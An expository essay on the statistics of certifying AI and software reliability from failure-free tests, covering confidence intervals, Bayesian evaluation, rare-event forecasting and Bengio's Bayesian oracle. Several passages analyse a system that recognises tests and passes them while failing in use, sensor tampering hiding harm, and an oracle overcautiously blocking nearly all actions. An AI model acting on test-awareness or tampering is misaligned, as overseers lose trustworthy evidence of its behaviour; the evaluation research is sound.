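Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much a long run without failures can show about software that people's lives depend on. Their main example was the requirement in civil aviation of fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

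They assumed that failures arrive at a constant unknown rate and gave that rate a flat prior. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another t hours is

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

Substituting 300 and 1,000 for the hours again gives 23%. After a run of any length without failure, the formula gives only even odds of another run as long. Starting from this prior, even odds of a billion hours without failure therefore require a billion failure-free hours first, or about 114,000 years.

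A stronger prior shortens the test, and Littlewood and Strigini calculated how strong it would have to be. Suppose a thousand-hour test must establish a 50% probability that a system will survive a million hours. One prior that gives this result already assigns a 45.8% probability to surviving that long, so the observer had to believe nearly the whole conclusion before the test. Littlewood and Strigini preferred the Bayesian approach because it gives a probability for the event itself, but they thought classical methods would usually agree with it to within an order of magnitude unless the prior was very strong.

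They then looked for other sources of confidence and found that each fell short. If all n earlier products of a development process met the requirement, and one knew nothing about the process beforehand, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next product a probability of (n+1)/(n+2) of meeting it too. Ten successes give only 92%. Redundancy falls short because the same inputs can be hard for both systems. Two systems that each fail on 0.9% of inputs would both fail on only 0.008% if their failures were independent. But if both fail only on the same hard 1% of inputs, and each fails independently on 90% of those, they fail together on 0.81%, a hundred times as often. Repairs don't help much either, because a fix can introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can show that it hasn't.

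Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence one can realistically collect. They reject the common reading of the 1993 paper as setting a numerical limit. They add that fast computers have made very long tests feasible, but that doubts about the test itself then become the main concern. For example, if the automatic check misses a third of failures, 300 recorded passes support a bound of about 1.5% instead of 0.99%. More tests lower both figures, but only if the check catches the other two thirds.

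The cost of testing still matters a good deal for AI systems. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 tests with no failures. That may be affordable for short prompts, but a single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars, and at $200 each the tests would cost $6 million. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion tests.

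### Error bars in AI evaluation

Until recently, most published test scores for language models came with no measure of uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed that researchers treat the questions in a test as a random draw from an infinite, imaginary population of questions. The score then estimates the model's average over that population, and for pass-or-fail questions its standard error is

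$$\sqrt{\frac{\bar s(1-\bar s)}{n}}$$

where $\bar s$ is the share of passes. The 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Miller's recipe is a good one for a large test with a middling score. After 300 passes out of 300, however, $\bar s$ is 1, so the standard error is 0 and so is the width of the interval.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to the recipe for this reason among others. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation behind the formula.) They point out that tests of advanced abilities are often small. FrontierMath has around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three. The alternatives they examine behave sensibly on a clean run:

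| Method | 95% interval for f after 300 passes |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0 to 0 |
| Wilson score interval | 0 to 1.26% |
| Clopper–Pearson (exact) | 0 to 1.22% |
| Uniform-prior posterior, 2.5% cut from each end | 0.008% to 1.22% |

The upper ends exceed 0.99% because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error on each side. The Bayesian interval excludes zero only because it always cuts off some probability at the lower end, so the exclusion isn't evidence that the system is imperfect.

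In simulations with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower on smaller tests. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or the Bayesian one. Their comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian interval because they drew the true scores from the same uniform distribution that it uses as a prior, though they also varied that distribution in an appendix.

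Researchers who write tools for evaluators disagree about whether to use frequentist or Bayesian methods. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a package that is frequentist by choice. The paper concedes that Bayesian methods are more principled for small samples and that people already misread confidence intervals as posterior probabilities.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, took the opposite approach in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses a hierarchical model, in which each group of questions has its own success rate and the rates come from a shared distribution. The estimate for a group with little data therefore also draws on data from the other groups. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the posterior mean success rate was 47% on 1,257 coding questions (95% interval 44% to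 49%) and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions (83% to 85%). Pooling all the questions would give about 78%, because most of them are about reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is midway between the two group estimates, and its interval is wide enough to include both.

The Institute's motive is practical, since some developers' safety policies have thresholds. Luettgau and colleagues imagine one at 25% correct answers on a dangerous-capability test. A model that scores 24.9% is not much safer than one that scores 25.1%. A posterior, unlike a point estimate, gives the probability that a model's true rate of correct answers is over the threshold.

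Two features of HiBayES would cause trouble with rare failures. Its prior is reasonable for ordinary test scores, but it gives the log-odds of success a spread of about 1, so the prior probability of a failure rate below 0.1% is roughly one in a million. HiBayES also declares two models equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Under a uniform prior, the interval for the pass rate runs from 47% to 100% for a system that has passed three tests out of three, and from 99% to 100% for one that has passed 300 out of 300. The rule would declare these two systems equivalent, although one has barely been tested.

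### Forecasting failures that no test showed

The gap between a test and a deployment has a simple formula, which *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives for a failure mode that occurs with probability ε. The chance that it is absent from m tests and then appears at least once in N uses is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^N\right]$$

At a failure rate of ε = 0.1%, the probability of passing all 300 tests and then failing at least once in 1,000 uses is 47%. With ε = 0.01% and a million uses, it is 97%, so one should expect a clean test followed by a failure.

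Pass-or-fail results discard information, because a model that refused a dangerous request may have come close to answering it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They rank the queries by this probability and extrapolate from the highest values. Extreme value theory suggests that, far enough into the tail, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by a constant, where p is the highest elicitation probability one should expect among them.

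For example, suppose that p is one in a million for the worst of 100 queries and one in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000. Then −log p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries, p will be about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. So although no test has produced a failure, the forecast is that at deployment someone will find a query that causes one about once in 60 tries.

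Jones and colleagues tried this on queries meant to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly used the probability of one specific harmful sentence as a proxy for success. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from a test of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Their method relies on the ten highest scores, so it is sensitive to which queries are in the test. The largest deployment they simulated was about a thousand times the size of the test, and real deployments can be far larger.

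Another approach is to make failures more common and then correct the estimate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample responses from an unsafe version of the model and weight each one by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful responses half the time and the real model does so once in 10,000. Of 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful, with an average weight of 0.0002. Adding their weights and dividing by 500 gives the correct estimate of 0.0001. With 500 samples from the real model, the chance of seeing any harmful response is under 5%. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples from the unsafe version are enough to estimate probabilities of this size. The method can still miss harmful responses that the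 real model gives but the unsafe version almost never does.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses the same statistical idea, and explains that tiny probabilities matter because, with a billion users running agents, a failure with a probability of one in a billion can happen many times. For long tasks, one can also multiply the probabilities of successive steps. If a disaster requires three steps, each with a 1% chance given the one before, its probability is one in a million. Testing each step from the point where the previous one has already happened takes hundreds of runs instead of millions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) builds on this technique, called multilevel splitting, to certify agents.

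All these estimates need to be checked against outcomes, but the usual scores do this badly. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the Brier score ranks a forecast of exactly zero above a forecast of 1%, because the squared error of forecasting zero is tiny. Log loss does the reverse, giving the zero forecast an infinite penalty at the first failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a family of proper scoring rules that stay finite at zero and let the evaluator penalise underestimates more than overestimates.

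### "This model is probably safe"

People want to know the probability that a particular model is safe, meaning that its failure rate is below 1%. For a frequentist, whether this model is safe is a fixed fact, and only the testing procedure has an error rate. For example, a model with a failure rate of 1% passes 300 tests without a failure 4.9% of the time.

The chance that a system that passed is safe also depends on how common safe systems were before the test, so it need not be 95%. If 90 of 100 systems never fail and the other 10 fail 1% of the time, about 90.5 will pass on average, and 99.5% of those are safe. If only 10 never fail and the other 90 fail 1% of the time, about 14.4 will pass the same test, and 69% of those are safe.

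If the 100 systems really exist, even a frequentist can accept 69% as the share of safe systems among those that pass. To get a probability for one new model, somebody has to choose its reference class, which could be all models from the same company, all models of its size, or all models trained to act as agents. The answer depends on that choice, as it did for the man who wanted to know his chance of living to 80. Littlewood and Strigini had the same problem with software. They knew of no measure of how similar two products are, so they couldn't say how much one product's record should count for another.

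A Bayesian can say that a single model is "probably safe", but must also state the prior behind that claim. If a developer gives the model a 50% prior probability of being perfect and a critic gives it 1%, the same 300 results can lead them to forecasts of 99.7% and 81%, even if they agree about everything else. The forecasts differ because they depend on each person's prior, so neither is a property of the model.

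A frequentist procedure also has to include everything the developer did. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a system, each of which fails 1% of the time, and releases the first that gets through 300 tests without a failure. The chance that at least one version passes is 40%, compared with 4.9% for a single version. A Bayesian who treats the versions as unrelated can ignore the failed ones, but that assumption is hard to defend if the same team built them all from the same data.

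### Independence and matching tests

The bound and the posterior both use the likelihood $(1-f)^{300}$, so both rely on its assumptions. If those assumptions are false, switching between frequentist and Bayesian methods doesn't fix the problem.

Suppose the 300 tests are really 30 tasks in ten wordings each, and the system always passes or fails all ten wordings of a task together. With only 30 independent results, the frequentist bound rises from 0.99% to 9.5%, and the uniform-prior mean from 0.33% to 3.1%. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, allowing for such groups tripled the standard error. The test's 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The corrected formula also gives a standard error of zero when every answer is right, so it doesn't help when a system passes every test.

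Failures can also cluster in time. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this with two unknowns, the probability that a run fails and the probability that it fails given that the previous run failed. If 1% of runs fail and a failure is followed by another 90% of the time, the system completes 300 runs without a failure 73% of the time, compared with 4.9% if runs were independent.

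The tests also have to resemble the later uses. If 10% of real uses are of a kind that never appeared among the tests, 300 passes can't bound the overall failure rate below about 10.9%, because the model might fail on every use of that kind. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and warn that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. One remedy is to test in deployment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes staged schemes for self-driving cars. A small early deployment limits the harm, and its record tightens the conservative bounds for the next stage.

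If a system behaves differently when it is being tested, more tests can't make the results representative of its behaviour in use. Suppose an assessor gives a 50% probability to "never fails", 5% to "recognises tests and passes them, but often fails in use", and spreads the other 45% evenly over ordinary failure rates. Under either of the first two hypotheses the system is certain to pass 300 tests, so the passes leave their odds at 10 to 1. The forecast probability of 1,000 uses without a failure is then about 91% instead of 99.7%, and it would still be about 91% after a million passes.

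If the system may behave differently under test than in real use, the frequentist bound remains valid for the failure rate under test, but the assessor needs the rate in real use. A Bayesian can include this possibility as a hypothesis with its own prior probability. This helps only if the assessor thinks of the hypothesis and gives it an honest weight, and the 300 passes don't help in choosing between a weight of 5% and one of 0.5%. Evidence for that choice has to come from elsewhere, such as records of real use or tests that the system can't distinguish from it.

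### A Bayesian oracle

One could estimate the risk of each action before a model takes it, instead of certifying the model once. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study when such estimates could come with a guarantee. They consider a set of theories of the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. An action is acceptable if even the most pessimistic plausible theory predicts little harm.

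The argument has these premises:

1. There is a countable list of theories, each of which assigns probabilities to observations, and the true theory is on it.
2. The prior gives the true theory a probability above zero.
3. Someone can compute the posterior over theories.
4. Each theory gives a probability of harm for the proposed action.
5. In the simpler version, the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and no two theories are the same distribution.

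With all five, the posterior eventually concentrates on the true theory. Bengio and colleagues then pick the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. Once there is enough data, the harm predicted by that theory is at least as high as the true harm.

The theorem's guarantee holds only after enough observations, and 300 passed tests may not be enough. Suppose the theories are failure rates of 0, 0.1% and 1%, with equal priors. After 300 passes, their posteriors are 55.9%, 41.4% and 2.7%. Multiplying each posterior by its failure rate and taking the largest product selects 0.1%. If the true rate is 1% and the clean run was luck, the guarantee hasn't yet taken effect, and the theorem doesn't specify how many observations it needs.

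The second version drops premise 5 and holds at all times, with a chosen probability of error δ. If a theory is true, the reciprocal of its posterior doesn't rise on average under Bayesian updating, so the chance that its posterior *ever* falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. One ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and the theories ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1−δ the true theory always stays in the set, and the highest harm predicted within the set is a valid upper bound.

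In the example, δ = 5% and a prior of one third require an α just under 1.67%. The 1% theory has a posterior of 2.7%, which is above α, so it stays in, and the bound on the risk of the next use is 1%. The posterior average risk is only 0.07%. After about 355 clean tests, the 1% theory drops out and the bound falls to 0.1%.

Premise 1 is the hardest to accept. If the true failure rate is 0.3%, none of the three theories is right. Bengio and colleagues note that the posterior then concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence. Here, that is the 0.1% theory. With enough data, the probability of the 1% theory falls to almost zero, and the oracle reports a third of the real risk with complete confidence. The error can't be detected from the posterior, as with the single pass rate fitted to two kinds of task. Adding more theories helps with failure rates, but nobody knows how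 to list theories of everything an AI agent might do.

Premise 2 is hard to apply because choosing α requires knowing the prior probability of the true theory, and nobody knows which theory that is. A tiny α is safer, but a long list of theories leaves little prior probability for each. If the theories were the settings of a network with a million 32-bit weights, and the prior were uniform, each setting would have a probability of $2^{-32{,}000{,}000}$. Many settings compute the same function, which helps, but the set would still include very strange theories, and any action would be dangerous according to some of them.

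Bengio and colleagues saw this overcaution in a small experiment. An agent chose among ten options with unknown rewards for up to 25 steps, and a reward above a threshold counted as an explosion that ended the run. The 1,024 possible reward rules started out equally probable. With α near zero, the oracle blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little. With α near one, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as blocking actions by the plain posterior average, which has no such guarantee. Even an oracle that knew the true rule couldn't keep the agent safe with a loose blocking threshold, because taking an action with a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

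The second version of the argument partly addresses deception. Suppose one theory holds that the data record harm, and another that they record only what the sensors report as harm. While the sensors work, the two theories predict the same data and keep their prior odds, just like "never fails" and "recognises tests". For a small enough α both stay in the set, so the oracle doesn't need to choose between them, and it can block the first attempt to tamper with the sensors if tampering counts as harm. Someone must still have put the sensor-report theory on the list.

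Premise 3 fails for any realistic system today. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate the posterior, but they list as an open problem that the agent might learn to find actions whose risk the approximation underestimates. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, many of them specialists in Bayesian deep learning, consider full posteriors over a language model's parameters out of reach in realistic systems (*Agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent*, 2026). They would leave the models as they are and put the Bayesian calculation in the software that decides which model or tool to call next, where the unknown can be as simple as whether a piece of code will pass its tests.

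A posterior over one yes-or-no question is easy to compute, but it can still be wrong if the evidence is not independent, as Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two checkers each approve the code, and each approval multiplies the odds that it works by nine. Starting from even odds, two independent approvals give odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of about 99%. If the second checker merely repeats the first one's judgement, the probability should be 90%. The safeguards they propose include discounting correlated evidence, recalibrating against measured outcomes and passing fragile cases to a person.
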